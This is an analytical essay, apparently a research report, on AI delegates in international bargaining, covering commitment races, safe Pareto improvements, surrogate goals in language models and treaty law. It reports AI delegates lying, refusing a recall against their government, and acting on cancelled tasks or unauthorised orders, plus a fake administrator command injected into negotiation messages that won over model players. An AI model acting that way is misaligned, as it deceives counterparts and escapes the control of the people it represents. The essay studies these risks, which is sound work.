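Duffy and colleagues also tested how easily a model's attitude toward an enemy can be changed. They set up a position in which all the other players regarded Turkey as hostile, then gave Turkey one round of talks to win them over. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Turkey could also insert a fake administrator's command telling the reader to obey, which won over about as many players as the best ordinary strategy and improved their attitude by more than twice as much. The players it fooled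 were all copies of Mistral-Small, and stronger models may resist better.

### What would test a commitment race directly

Most of these experiments measure escalation or promise-keeping, and few let an agent make a commitment it can't take back before it learns the other side's position. Payne's models could abandon any signal on the same turn they sent it. Contracts in CT-Bench bound the players only after both had agreed. Chupilkin's agents did act irreversibly without knowing the other side's position, but in a game where giving way was never the best reply to an attack.

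Payne's models seldom gave way to threats, which counts somewhat against the argument's premise that the other side adapts to a commitment. The broken contracts point to a different worry. If nobody can trust a delegate's word, a government that wants others to believe its delegate will look for something firmer, most obviously an irrevocable commitment. A government could also lock its position because it feared its delegate might fall for a fake command.

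A direct test could use the game of dividing 100 points. Two models would negotiate for, say, 20 rounds, each with a private minimum below which no deal would be better. In any round, a model could make offers, ask questions or lock in a demand. Once it locked in a demand, the software would block it from accepting less. If the two locked demands added up to more than 100, each side would get only what it would have had without a deal. The instructions would tell each model to do well for its principal and would not mention speed or winning.

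Comparing several versions of the game would separate a race from other kinds of failure:

| Version | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| No locks | How many talks fail through secrecy or poor bargaining alone |
| The other side learns of a lock only at the end | How often models lock when it cannot influence anyone |
| The other side learns of a lock after three rounds | Whether models lock sooner when it can, and how often demands collide |
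| The other side learns of a lock at once | Whether quicker discovery prevents collisions or makes models hurry more |
| No lock takes effect until both sides have read it and can respond | Whether a waiting period removes the problem |

If models were racing to commit first, they would lock their demands much earlier when the other side could find out in time to give way than when it could not. They would also lock before asking about the other side's minimum, even with plenty of rounds left. If they locked equally early whether or not the other side could find out in time, the cause would be haste or a misunderstanding of the rules. If they mostly declined to lock, or locked demands near 50, there would be less reason to worry about premature commitment by delegates of this kind.

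The test would need many more games than Payne's 21. In the earlier model, two states that can commit to a demand of 60 collide 4% of the time. Distinguishing that rate from 10% takes roughly 280 games in each version. Running that many is practical with software, and researchers could run the same game with people for comparison. Chlaß and Miettinen's players asked for roughly equal shares when they could bind themselves, and it would be useful to know whether models do the same.

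In a further version, people could play ministers in charge of the models. Each would write a delegate's instructions, decide whether to let it lock in commitments, and earn money according to the result. After each game, the researchers could tell the ministers what the others had chosen and see whether more of them let their delegates lock in commitments the next time. This would test the argument's least certain premise, that one government's decision to hand over the power to commit would push others to do the same.

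## Commitments that reduce the cost of failed bargaining

If AI delegates raced to commit, governments could bar them from making any commitments. But that would also rule out deals that depend on firm promises, such as the one in which B removes its pumps before A withdraws its boats. Some researchers have instead looked for commitments that two sides could make in advance to reduce the harm if their demands later conflict.

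### Instructions the other side can read

These proposals build on conditional commitments, whose content depends on what the other side has committed to. The standard example is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two states have troops on a shared border, and each must decide whether to withdraw without knowing what the other will do. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, use these payoffs for the game, with A's points first:

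| | B withdraws | B stays |
|---|---|---|
| **A withdraws** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A stays** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each side gets one more point by staying, whatever the other does. Both therefore stay and get 2 points each, although both would prefer 3.

Suppose each state leaves the decision to a delegate bound by written instructions, and each delegate reads the other's instructions before acting. A tells its delegate to withdraw if the other delegate's instructions are identical to its own, and otherwise to stay. If B writes the same instructions, both withdraw, but if B writes anything else, A's troops stay and B gets at most 2 points. Neither state can do better by changing its instructions, so this is an equilibrium. Game theorists call it a program equilibrium because the instructions can be a computer program that takes the other side's program as input.

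This works without a court or any future dealings between the two states, because a state that planned to cheat would have to write different instructions, and the other delegate would see them. Governments could do something similar without AI. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) suggest in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* that countries in climate talks might pass laws that bind them to a policy only if other countries' laws contain certain terms.

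Conditional programs are less helpful when the two sides want different deals. Like the programs for conditional disclosure, they can support many outcomes, as Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004. When two states divide 100 points, these outcomes include both a 50–50 split and an 80–20 split. If each state writes a program that accepts only its own favourite division, their demands still clash.

### Changing the game without choosing a winner

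Oesterheld and Conitzer's proposal avoids the question of who should get what. In their example, geologists find oil in a desert between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether the army should claim the desert or only guard the border. If both armies claim the desert, they go to war and each country gets −3 points. If only one does, its country gets 2 points and the other gets 0. If neither does, each country gets 1. The parliaments trust their commissions but can't predict what they will choose.

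Suppose the parliaments tell both commissions to leave the armies at home and decide only whether to send a leader to demand the desert. They also tell the commissions to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were as bad as the war, perhaps by cutting the commissioners' pay accordingly. The commissions now face a choice with the same structure as before, so they should make the same demands. If only one commission would have claimed the desert, its country still gets it. But if both would have, the result is now a diplomatic quarrel, worth 1 point to each country, instead of a war.

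This is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change to how the sides bargain that leaves each at least as well off whatever their original strategies were. An agreement to take 1 point each would not be an SPI, because it would hurt a country that was going to get 2.

The argument rests on two assumptions about the commissions. First, they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and removing such options doesn't affect their other choices. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. The second assumption is easier to doubt, because commissioners who know that nobody will die might hold out longer, even if their pay depends on treating the quarrel as a war. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that labels and context can affect how people play, but leave this out of their model.

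Neither parliament could safely give these instructions alone, because the other could send its army into an undefended desert. Each therefore tells its commission to follow them only if the other parliament has given matching instructions, and to send the army otherwise. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that conditional instructions like these can make any SPI a program equilibrium, provided each side would have received at least as much in the original game as it could secure against a hostile opponent.

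### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal is a kind of SPI that needs only one side to change its delegate. In the river example, A threatened to blockade B's ports, which would reduce A's payoff from 20 points to 15 and B's from 20 to 5.

Suppose B gives its delegate the extra goal of stopping A from scrapping its own ships. The delegate must treat the loss of 5 points' worth of A's ships as if it were as bad for B as the blockade. A can then threaten to scrap the ships instead. The delegate is just as likely to give in, and A loses no more by carrying out this threat than it would by blockading B. But if the delegate refuses and A follows through, B still has 20 points instead of 5.

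A surrogate goal removes only the harm from threats that fail. B can still be extorted, since it ends up with a bad treaty whenever its delegate gives in. B could instead commit never to give in to threats, but that would leave A worse off, and it could end badly if A had already committed to the blockade.

The threatener also needs a reason to switch to the new threat, so the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the delegate care slightly more about the surrogate goal than about the original one. This gives the threatener a small reward for switching, and may let it demand very slightly more.

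Getting the equivalence right would be harder between states than in this example. A blockade would probably anger other countries, while scrapping ships would not. If B left that difference out of the calculation, A would risk less by making threats and would probably make more of them.

### Honouring a simulated war

Another kind of SPI adds a renegotiation clause to each delegate's instructions. Each delegate still makes the demands it would have made without the clause. If the demands are incompatible and both delegates have similar clauses, each proposes a less harmful outcome than conflict, and they carry it out if their proposals match. Otherwise the conflict goes ahead.

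For a territorial dispute, the less harmful outcome could be a lottery or a simulated war. In the earlier example, A had a 60% chance of winning the disputed territory, and war was worth 55 points to A and 30 to B after losses of 5 and 10 from the fighting. A lottery with the same odds is worth 60 to A and 40 to B because it avoids those losses.

A simulation has an advantage over a lottery if the two states disagree about their odds of winning a war. Suppose A thinks it would win 80% of the time and B thinks A would win only half the time. A expects 75 points from a war and B expects 40. These add up to 115, so no division of the territory and no lottery with fixed odds satisfies both. But if both trust a simulator to predict the war accurately, A expects 80 points from the simulation and B expects 50. Both prefer the simulation to fighting, even though they still disagree about who is stronger.

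The difficulty comes afterwards, when the loser has to hand over territory that its army could still defend. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat, in which champions fight in place of their armies, as a historical precedent, though it notes important differences. Single combat had the same problem, since the losing champion's army could attack anyway.

### How a softer landing can backfire

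In the game of dividing 100 points, states commit more often when failure is less harmful. The effect is much larger when the demand is 80. If a clash leaves both with nothing, each state commits 60% of the time, they clash 36% of the time, and each gets an average of 32 points.

Suppose the states agree that each will get 20 points instead of nothing after a clash. If they commit as often as before, they still clash in 36% of cases, so each state's expected payoff rises by 7.2 points to 39.2.

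But the agreement also changes what each state wants to do. A state that gives way to a demand for 80 gets 20 points, and now it also gets 20 if it commits and the demands clash. Committing therefore has no downside, and it still brings 80 points instead of 50 if the other state stays flexible. If both respond by always committing, they always clash and each gets 20, which is much worse than the 32 they expected without the agreement. A smaller fallback has a milder version of the same effect:

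| Each gets after a clash | Each expects if demands don't change | Chance of a clash if both adjust | Each expects if both adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 36% | 32 |
| 10 | 35.6 | 56% | 27.5 |
| 20 | 39.2 | 100% | 20 |

Insurers face the same problem when people take less care because they are covered. A state will want assurance that the other won't demand more because of the fallback. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two forms this assurance could take.

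One is participation independence, which means that a state's demands are the same as they would have been if the other side had refused to take part in the SPI. If A's demands meet this condition, B can sign the fallback agreement without worrying that signing will make A's delegate more aggressive.

However, A might have raised its demands earlier, when it first expected B to sign. Suppose A tells its delegate to demand 80 points whether or not B signs. This satisfies participation independence, but B now gets 20 if it signs and at most 20 if it refuses. B could have expected 32 if nobody had thought of a fallback.

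Foreknowledge independence rules this out. It requires A to make the same demands it would have made if it had known, before choosing them, that B would not take part. In the example, A would have to keep committing only 60% of the time.

Researchers haven't settled whether states would need the stricter property. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, some consider it important, but the exact argument for it is less clear. The property would at least protect both sides if the SPI failed, because neither would have raised its demands expecting failed bargaining to do less harm.

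Ministers who know that a surrogate goal will direct any threats at something worthless have little reason to moderate their demands. A delegate that already has the surrogate goal takes those threats seriously, so it has the usual reasons for restraint. Foreknowledge independence may therefore be easier to achieve if the delegate sets the demands, but that would mean giving it more power than many governments would want to.

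### When each side would agree

An SPI leaves everyone better off if everyone adopts it, but a state might still fear that offering one would weaken its position. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé work out when each side would choose a renegotiation clause for its own benefit. Their main conditions are:

- Each side submits a program, without having seen the other's, and the programs can then read each other exactly.
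- Each side chooses the program that it expects to do best. Its beliefs about the other side's program may be wrong.
- Each side is certain that the other won't punish it for having the clause. If the two programs don't end up renegotiating, the other side's program treats it as if the clause weren't there.
- A side that expects the same payoff with or without the clause includes it.

Under these conditions, adding the clause can't hurt. If the other program has no such clause, the result is the same as before. If both have one but their proposals don't match, the programs carry out their original plans. If the proposals match, both sides do at least as well as they would have without the clauses.

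The condition about punishment seems the least likely to hold for states. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that a side might base its demands on a crude fact about its opponent, such as whether the opponent uses SPIs at all. For example, a government whose neighbour offers to settle disputes by simulated war might conclude that the neighbour is afraid of a real one, and demand more. The requirement to submit programs independently is also unrealistic in diplomacy, where one side often announces its position first. The center has unpublished work suggesting that the main argument holds without this requirement, but says this needs checking.

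Even if both sides want an SPI, they may want different ones. In the desert example, Aliceland might propose that it get the oil whenever both sides make unarmed demands, and Bobbesia might propose that it get the oil instead. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that a country can benefit even if it accepts whatever SPI the other side prefers, as long as no further safe improvement is possible, because almost any such SPI is better than a war.

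DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution that requires less deference. Each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept in place of the conflict, and this set can depend on the other side's program. If the two sets overlap, a rule agreed in advance picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. They show that, under a similar assumption about punishment, each side is willing to include outcomes that guarantee both sides a minimum, defined as the least each could get in any efficient deal. If two states can each demand 80 out of 100 points, the minimum is 20 points each.

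The reasoning is that a state gains nothing by holding out if it gets 20 after a clash, because it would do at least as well by giving way completely. But the fallback example shows that this isn't enough to prevent tougher demands, since the same 20 points meant that a state lost nothing by committing. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges a related flaw in the published program, which offers the fallback unconditionally and so leaves the other side with little to lose by being more aggressive. It thinks making the offer conditional would probably fix this.

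DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that this minimum is the most that can be guaranteed. In the example, the two states could still waste 60 of the 100 points.

### How early commitments could rule these out

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default, but worries that people or earlier systems might accidentally prevent this. A delegate bound to demand 80 points and to sign no side agreements could not accept a fallback, even if both governments later wanted one. Officials might have given it those instructions only to keep it from being talked into a bad deal.

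In an example from AI safety, the center considers developers who strictly forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could approve the change, the system would be unable to adopt a surrogate goal. The center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when it is impossible to consult anyone. That exception would be hard to justify to a government, because a system that wrongly detected a loss of contact could change its own goals during a crisis.

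The order in which a state makes its commitments may matter too. Surrogate goals arguably work only if the delegate adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. Otherwise the other side may suspect that whoever set the demands already knew the threats would be harmless. So a government that fixed its negotiating position first and then looked for ways to make failure safer might be too late.

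In its April 2026 research plan, the center proposes testing whether language models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. It also reports an impression from its own work that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs. The center is cautious about using the tests to change how models bargain in general, because a model that learned to put off all commitments might also put off useful ones.

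### Promises that others can check afterwards

Surrogate goals and renegotiation clauses both require the other side to know how a delegate makes decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) that depend only on promises outsiders can check by watching what happens. Ministers could make such promises without using AI.

In the main example, melting ice opens a sea passage between two countries. Each country chooses whether to claim only the disputed middle of the passage or all of it, including the other's waters, and whether to send its navy or just announce the claim. Claiming the whole passage would cause international outrage, so each country would normally claim only the middle. If one sends its navy and the other doesn't, the first gets 5 points and the second gets none. If neither does, they share control and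 get 2 points each. If both do, they fight and get −10 each.

The countries could do better by letting one of them control the whole passage, which would be worth 8 points to the owner and −1 to the other. But they would disagree about which country that should be. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that they play a "token game", in which each country writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper and they turn the papers over together. The countries have agreed in advance what each result means:

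- If only one wrote "navy", it has a two-thirds chance of getting the whole passage and the other has a one-third chance. They expect 5 points and 2 points, compared with 5 and 0 in the real dispute.
- If neither did, they share control a fifth of the time and otherwise toss a coin for the whole passage. Each expects 3.2 points instead of 2.
- If both did, they toss a coin to decide between sharing control and going to war. Each expects −4 points instead of −10. (The paper gives −5.5 here, but this doesn't fit its own formula.)

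Each payoff in the game on paper is 0.6 times the original payoff, plus 2 points. The game therefore has the same structure as the real dispute, so the countries should write down the moves they would have made anyway. Whatever those moves are, both countries do at least as well as they would have in the real dispute.

The agreement has to include the possibility of a real war. If the consequence of both countries writing "navy" were mild, both would write it, just as a fallback of 20 points made both states commit to demanding 80. But it is hard to imagine a government starting a war because of a coin toss, and if neither side believed the other would, the token game would no longer deter them.

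Sauerberg and Oesterheld also study promises not to use certain options, which they call disarmament. Diplomats are most familiar with this kind of promise, but in large games it can take extremely long to work out whether a suitable set of them exists. They also find that if both sides can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, an SPI exists whenever the default could lead to a wasteful result. But governments can't normally see each other's private plans.

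### How often such improvements exist

An SPI can exist only if the original dispute has better outcomes that the two sides can use as replacements. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, estimated how often SPIs exist by generating 350,000 random two-player games. Each player had three to nine options, and the payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 1.

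| Method | Games with an SPI |
|---|---|
| Agree on a single outcome or lottery | 8% |
| Give delegates different goals, as in the desert example | 6% |
| Play a token game | 9% |
| Play a token game, with the option to destroy some of one's own gains | 11% |
| Play a token game, with payments between the players | 46% |

Payments make by far the largest difference. However, in 33% of all games, token games with payments could improve the result for only one player and left the other's unchanged. A government would find it hard to defend a complicated agreement that helped only its rival, even if the agreement did not leave it worse off.

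Payments also made it harder to choose between SPIs. In games where the players preferred different SPIs, a player who accepted the other's favourite got on average 9% of its own largest possible gain with payments, compared with 46% with changed goals and no payments. The games had random payoffs, unlike real disputes, so these percentages are better for comparing the methods than for predicting how many treaties could use them.

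Payments between the two states don't help in the game of dividing 100 points. Every result except a clash already shares out all 100 points, so there is nothing left to add to those results, and improving only the clash would change the structure of the game. For such cases, Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose bringing in an outside investor.

The two states first agree not to fight if both commit to demanding 80. Instead, they will divide the 100 points peacefully and then give all of them to an investor, so each ends up with nothing, as it would have after a real clash. Before playing, they sell the investor the right to this payment. An investor who expects both states to make that demand 36% of the time would pay up to 36 points for it. If the states get the full 36 points and split them evenly, each expects 32 points from the game and 18 from the sale, or 50 in total.

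This avoids the problem with the fallback of 20. Each state keeps its 18 points whatever happens, and a clash harms it as much as before, so it has no reason to commit more often. But the states must not make other commitments before the sale, since they could get a better price by making a clash more likely. The investor must not be able to influence the talks, because it profits if they fail. Most importantly, the states must be able to turn what they are fighting over into money and give all of it away. That might be possible for oil revenue, but not for a holy site or a border.

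Finding an SPI takes some computation, but this is probably a smaller obstacle than agreeing to one. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) show in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* that it can be very hard to work out whether one game is a safe improvement on another when the assumptions about how people play are arbitrary. Under more natural assumptions, such as the two in the desert example, simple chains of inference are enough.

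### Surrogate goals in language models

Defining a surrogate goal does not guarantee that a language model will follow it. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) ran what they believe are the first experiments on getting language models to do so, reported in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They built 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same amount. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its business directory. The ordinary threat is to spend money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn that money.

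The aim was for a model to give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one. The researchers sampled 20 answers for each scenario and compared three main methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained a model on example answers in which it treated both kinds of threat alike.
- A three-step method used the model several times. It first decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as the ordinary one, and finally answered the rewritten version in a fresh conversation.

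Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour most closely, the three-step method was nearly as close, and the prompt alone did much worse. The three-step method works partly because it withholds the fact that the threat was harmless from the model that makes the decision. With that information, the model might be less likely to give in.

The researchers also checked for side effects. They wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, and measured how much each method changed the model's choices. The three-step method changed the probability of acting by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9. The prompt changed it by a little over 5 points when the model could reason first and by more than 10 when it couldn't. The prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at standard tests of ability, apparently because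 it refused more questions. The other methods had little or no effect on those tests.

These results are encouraging but narrow. The models tested were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are several generations old, and current models would probably follow the instructions better. The models could only choose whether to give in, while a diplomat could also stall, make a counter-offer or ask an ally for help. Some models originally gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones, so the researchers had to add instructions against this before testing.

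The experiments also tested only the side receiving the threats. Nobody tested whether a threatener would notice the surrogate goal, believe in it and switch to the harmless threat. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the method depends on the threatener doing so. If A doesn't believe that B's delegate cares about A's ships, it will threaten the blockade as before.

### What a state would have to reveal

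Each method requires the other side to be able to check something different:

| Method | What the other side must be able to check |
|---|---|
| Matching instructions | The full instructions, and that the delegate follows them |
| Surrogate goal | That the delegate cares as much about the surrogate as about the real target, and that its government won't overrule it |
| Renegotiation clause | What the delegate would have demanded if the other side had no such clause |
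| Simulated war | The true strength of both armed forces |
| Token game | What each side wrote, the result of the random draw, and what each side did next |

States would find most of these hard to provide. They can't yet readily verify each other's AI systems, and an army that entered its weak points into a simulator would run the same risk as one that admitted foreign inspectors. A sealed machine would help only if both governments believed that nobody had tampered with it.

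A could use its delegate's instructions to prove participation independence more easily than foreknowledge independence. If B can read those instructions, it can see what the delegate would do if B refused to sign, but not what A's ministers would have written if they had never expected a fallback. A could give a neutral country a dated copy of its demands before anyone proposed a fallback, though B might still suspect that A had expected the proposal.

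The Center on Long-Term Risk is studying whether surrogate goals could reduce how much a state has to prove to the other side. If a government gave its delegate a surrogate goal and left all the bargaining to it, the other side might need to verify only the change of goal. But the government would also have to prove that it had given up control. Ministers would be reluctant to give it up, and outsiders would find it difficult to confirm that they had.

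More transparency could also make conflict worse. It lets AI systems verify cooperative commitments, but as *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes, it can also make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive.

Token games avoid much of this risk because they don't require either side to let the other inspect its delegate. But neither side can be sure that the other will keep its word. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that courts or the fear of a damaged reputation could enforce the promises. Between states, that would probably be enough for a dispute over fishing quotas, but a country that had just lost a strategic sea passage on a coin toss would be strongly tempted to send its navy anyway.

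## Who can bind a state, and what limits an AI delegate could be given

A simpler way to guard against premature commitment is to limit what a delegate may sign. Governments have long limited human envoys this way, because an envoy abroad could once agree to terms weeks before anyone at home heard about them. Most of the rules for envoys are now in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which took effect in 1980. United Nations records list 119 parties. The United States is not among them, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law.

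### From signature to ratification

A negotiator who settles the wording of a treaty has not yet bound anyone, because the states' representatives still have to sign it. Under Article 12 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signature binds a state at once if the treaty provides for this, if the negotiating states agreed that it would, or if the state made that intention clear. Otherwise the state usually binds itself later by ratifying the treaty (Article 14). Ratification is an act towards the other states, separate from any vote in parliament that the government may need to win first.

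Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, most representatives need full powers, a document in which their state authorises them to negotiate, sign or consent to a treaty on its behalf. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers don't need one. An ambassador can settle the text of a treaty with the host country without full powers, but generally can't bind the state to it. The International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that drafted the convention, saw full powers mainly as a safeguard for the other side, which needs to know that the person it is dealing with can act for the state.

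If someone without authority signs a treaty, the signature has no legal effect under Article 8 unless the state later confirms it. In one case the commission mentions, the American minister to Romania signed two conventions in 1908 without authority. He had obtained full powers for one of them by misleading his government about what he was going to sign. In another, a delegate at Stresa, Italy, signed a 1951 convention on cheese names for both Norway and Sweden, although apparently only Norway had authorised him. Little harm followed, because these treaties still needed ratification and later received it.

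Until the 19th century, a sovereign who ratified a treaty was only confirming that the envoy had held valid powers, and had to ratify if they were in order. As parliaments gained control over treaties, ratification became a decision about the treaty itself, which gave governments a second chance to reject what their envoys had agreed. But by the 1960s states were concluding a very large proportion of their treaties without ratification.

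Signing a treaty has some effect even before ratification. Under Article 18, a state that has signed must not defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it won't join. If A had signed a treaty giving B the bay, A could not empty the bay of fish before ratification. A could free itself from this duty by announcing that it would not ratify, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

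### Whether an AI could hold full powers

The convention defines full powers as a document "designating a person or persons" to represent a state. Hutchinson, in *The Juridical Nature of Article 7 of the Vienna Convention* (1996), endorses an earlier remark that Article 7 is the only article connecting treaties with the actions of human beings, and adds that states can act only through people. Read literally, then, the convention does not let an AI hold full powers. But the drafters had little reason to think about machines in the 1960s, so the word "person" is weak evidence that they meant to exclude machines.

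Governments that wanted to delegate could probably get around the wording. A minister with full powers could have software attach her electronic signature to whatever the AI accepts, and other states would then have a document signed by the minister. Article 11 also allows states to express consent "by any other means if so agreed". Two governments could therefore sign an ordinary treaty that binds them to any weekly fishing quotas their delegates both accept. No international court is known to have ruled on either arrangement.

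The wording gives more protection to a government that never meant to delegate. If its AI accepted a deal without such an arrangement in place, the government could reply that nobody with authority had agreed. It would lose that defence if it then relied on the deal, because the commission treats that reliance as confirmation.

### When a state can escape a bad treaty

Once a state has properly consented, it can escape only on narrow grounds. Articles 46 to 52 of the United Nations convention cover defects in its consent:

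| Article | When the consent fails | What this could mean for an AI delegate |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | The state obviously broke a fundamental rule of its own law on making treaties | The delegate accepts a deal that plainly needed a vote in parliament |
| 47 | The representative ignored a specific limit, and the other side knew of the limit beforehand | A secret minimum in the delegate's instructions gives no protection |
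| 48 | The state was mistaken about a fact essential to its consent, and did not contribute to the mistake | A state that failed to test its own software may have contributed |
| 49 | Another negotiating state deceived it | A delegate that lies about the facts could cost its own state the treaty |
| 50 | Another negotiating state corrupted its representative | The nearest match for a hidden command planted in the delegate's reading |
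| 51 | Someone coerced its representative personally | Hard to apply to software |
| 52 | Someone used or threatened force in breach of the UN Charter | A treaty that A obtained by threatening to blockade B's ports would be void |

Suppose B secretly tells its delegate to accept nothing below 35 points, and the delegate mistakenly gives binding consent to 25. Under Article 47, B probably can't use the secret instruction to escape the agreement. But if B reveals the limit beforehand, A has little reason to offer more than 35. B can instead announce that nothing binds it until a minister confirms. This protects B without revealing what it would accept.

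Article 52 makes the blockade less attractive, but A could still threaten to cut off trade, because the drafters did not extend the article to economic pressure. Even if the treaty is void, B would have to challenge it, and might not dare to while A's navy was nearby.

For most other defects, such as error, fraud or corruption, a state can lose the right to object under Article 45 if it learns of the defect and then behaves as if the treaty were valid. A government whose delegate signs hundreds of agreements would therefore need to review them fairly soon after signing.

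### Promises outside treaties

States can also bind themselves without signing anything. In July 1919 Denmark was seeking recognition of its sovereignty over all of Greenland. Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, told the Danish envoy in conversation that Norway would not make difficulties. But in 1931 Norway declared part of eastern Greenland Norwegian. Two years later the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for Denmark and held that Ihlen's reply obliged Norway not to contest Danish sovereignty.

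In the *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974), the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by public promises it had made to nobody in particular. Australia and New Zealand had sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests over the South Pacific, and France refused to take part in the proceedings. During 1974 the French president and his ministers said publicly that they would stop atmospheric testing after that year's series. Because these statements were binding, the court found that it had nothing left to decide.

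The International Law Commission's *Unilateral Acts of States* (2006) sets out when a state's unilateral statements bind it. They can be spoken or written, but they must be clear and specific and show that the state means to be bound. Courts should interpret doubtful ones narrowly. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can make them, as can others the state has authorised in a particular field. A state can't revoke one arbitrarily, and a court would consider how far others had relied on it.

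A minister's vague speech seldom passes this test, but an AI delegate's messages might, because they would be precise and both sides would keep copies. If a ministry had announced that its delegate spoke for it on fishing, a rival could argue that "we will leave the bay by June" was a binding promise, although the ministry could again defend itself by pointing to the word "person". The ministry could remove most of this risk by stating in every message that nothing binds the state until a minister confirms it.

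### The envoy who ignored his recall

In April 1847, during its war with Mexico, the United States sent Nicholas Trist, the chief clerk of the State Department, to travel with the army and negotiate a peace. President James Polk gave him a draft treaty. The first talks failed, and in October Polk ordered Trist home. The order took nearly six weeks to arrive. By then the American army held Mexico City, and a new Mexican government was willing to negotiate. Trist believed that Polk had not known this when he wrote the order, and that the moderates in the new government might lose power before a replacement could arrive. He stayed, explained his decision in a 65-page letter, and signed the Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo on 2 February 1848.

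Trist no longer had authority to sign, and the Mexican negotiators knew it. Polk was furious, but the terms were close to those he had originally told Trist to get. Mexico accepted the Rio Grande as the border of Texas and gave up California and New Mexico, and the United States paid it $15 million. If Polk had rejected the treaty, he would have had to ask a divided Congress for more men and money to continue the war. He sent the treaty to the Senate, which amended and approved it by 38 votes to 14.

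The United States got its original terms and an end to the fighting, but gave up the chance to demand the additional land that some of Polk's supporters wanted. Mexico lost about half of the territory it claimed, but recovered its capital and avoided those larger demands. Trist lost his job and was not paid until 1871 for the months after his recall.

Trist's case counts against the view that a delegate should always obey. He knew more than his government did, and his disobedience probably left both countries better off than continuing the war would have. But disobeying was fairly safe, because the treaty would bind neither country unless the Senate approved it. An AI delegate that refused a recall might have equally good reasons or might have misunderstood the situation, and its government would have trouble telling which.

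A recall would reach an AI delegate at once, but current models do not reliably recognise who has the authority to cancel a task. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as assistants in a simulated office. The assistant promises one person that it will do something later, such as book a room, and then someone tries to cancel the request. Only the person who received the promise, or someone authorised by that person or by the office's rules, can properly cancel it.

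Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, carried out the task in 69% of runs after that person had cancelled it, often a few turns after acknowledging the cancellation. Some larger models made the opposite mistake and dropped the task when a colleague with no authority directly told them to. Qwen3.8-27B did this in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. When the right person cancelled the task and a colleague then said to go ahead, five of the six models obeyed the colleague at least two-thirds of the time.

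A short written policy on who could cancel a promise helped a good deal. With it, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped promises on an unauthorised person's word, without checking, in only 1% of cases. The smaller models still often carried out cancelled tasks, but keeping a running list of open promises stopped this in four of the five models tested with one. Adding the list to the policy raised GPT-6 Luna's accuracy from 49% to 83%.

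Diplomacy is very different from booking rooms, partly because a rival might impersonate a minister. It also involves two kinds of cancellation. State A's minister can order A's delegate to stop keeping a promise to state B, but only B can release A from the promise. A delegate that confused the two might treat the minister's order as a release and break A's promise.

### What the telegraph changed

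Trist could act alone because no telegraph line reached Mexico City. The first lasting cable across the Atlantic opened in 1866, and over the following decades governments gained much closer control of their envoys.

Faster messages could prevent conflicts based on old news. In June 1812 the British government announced that it would suspend trade restrictions that were one of America's main grievances. Two days later, before the news could cross the ocean, Congress declared war. A transatlantic telegraph might have prevented or at least delayed that war, though the United States had other complaints.

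But slow messages also gave angry governments time to calm down. In November 1861 an American warship stopped the *Trent*, a British mail ship, and seized two Confederate envoys. Britain demanded their release and prepared for war. An Atlantic cable had failed in 1858, so letters took about two weeks each way. By late December Abraham Lincoln's government was ready to let the men go. Some contemporaries thought a working cable would have led to war.

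The telegraph also reduced envoys' independence. Horace Rumbold, a British ambassador in Vienna, complained that it had demoralised diplomats who had once had to act for themselves. A government that decided everything from the capital made less use of what its envoy could see on the spot.

The telegraph sped up messages, but ministers still needed as long to read and discuss them. AI delegates could leave ministers further behind, because the delegates could exchange replies in seconds while the ministers were still reading the first offer. A government could always recall its delegate, but it might not realize in time that it needed to.

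### Requiring human approval

The most obvious limit is to require ratification, or some simpler approval by a person, for every deal. This would catch many mistakes before they bound anyone and make a delegate's rash demand easier to withdraw.

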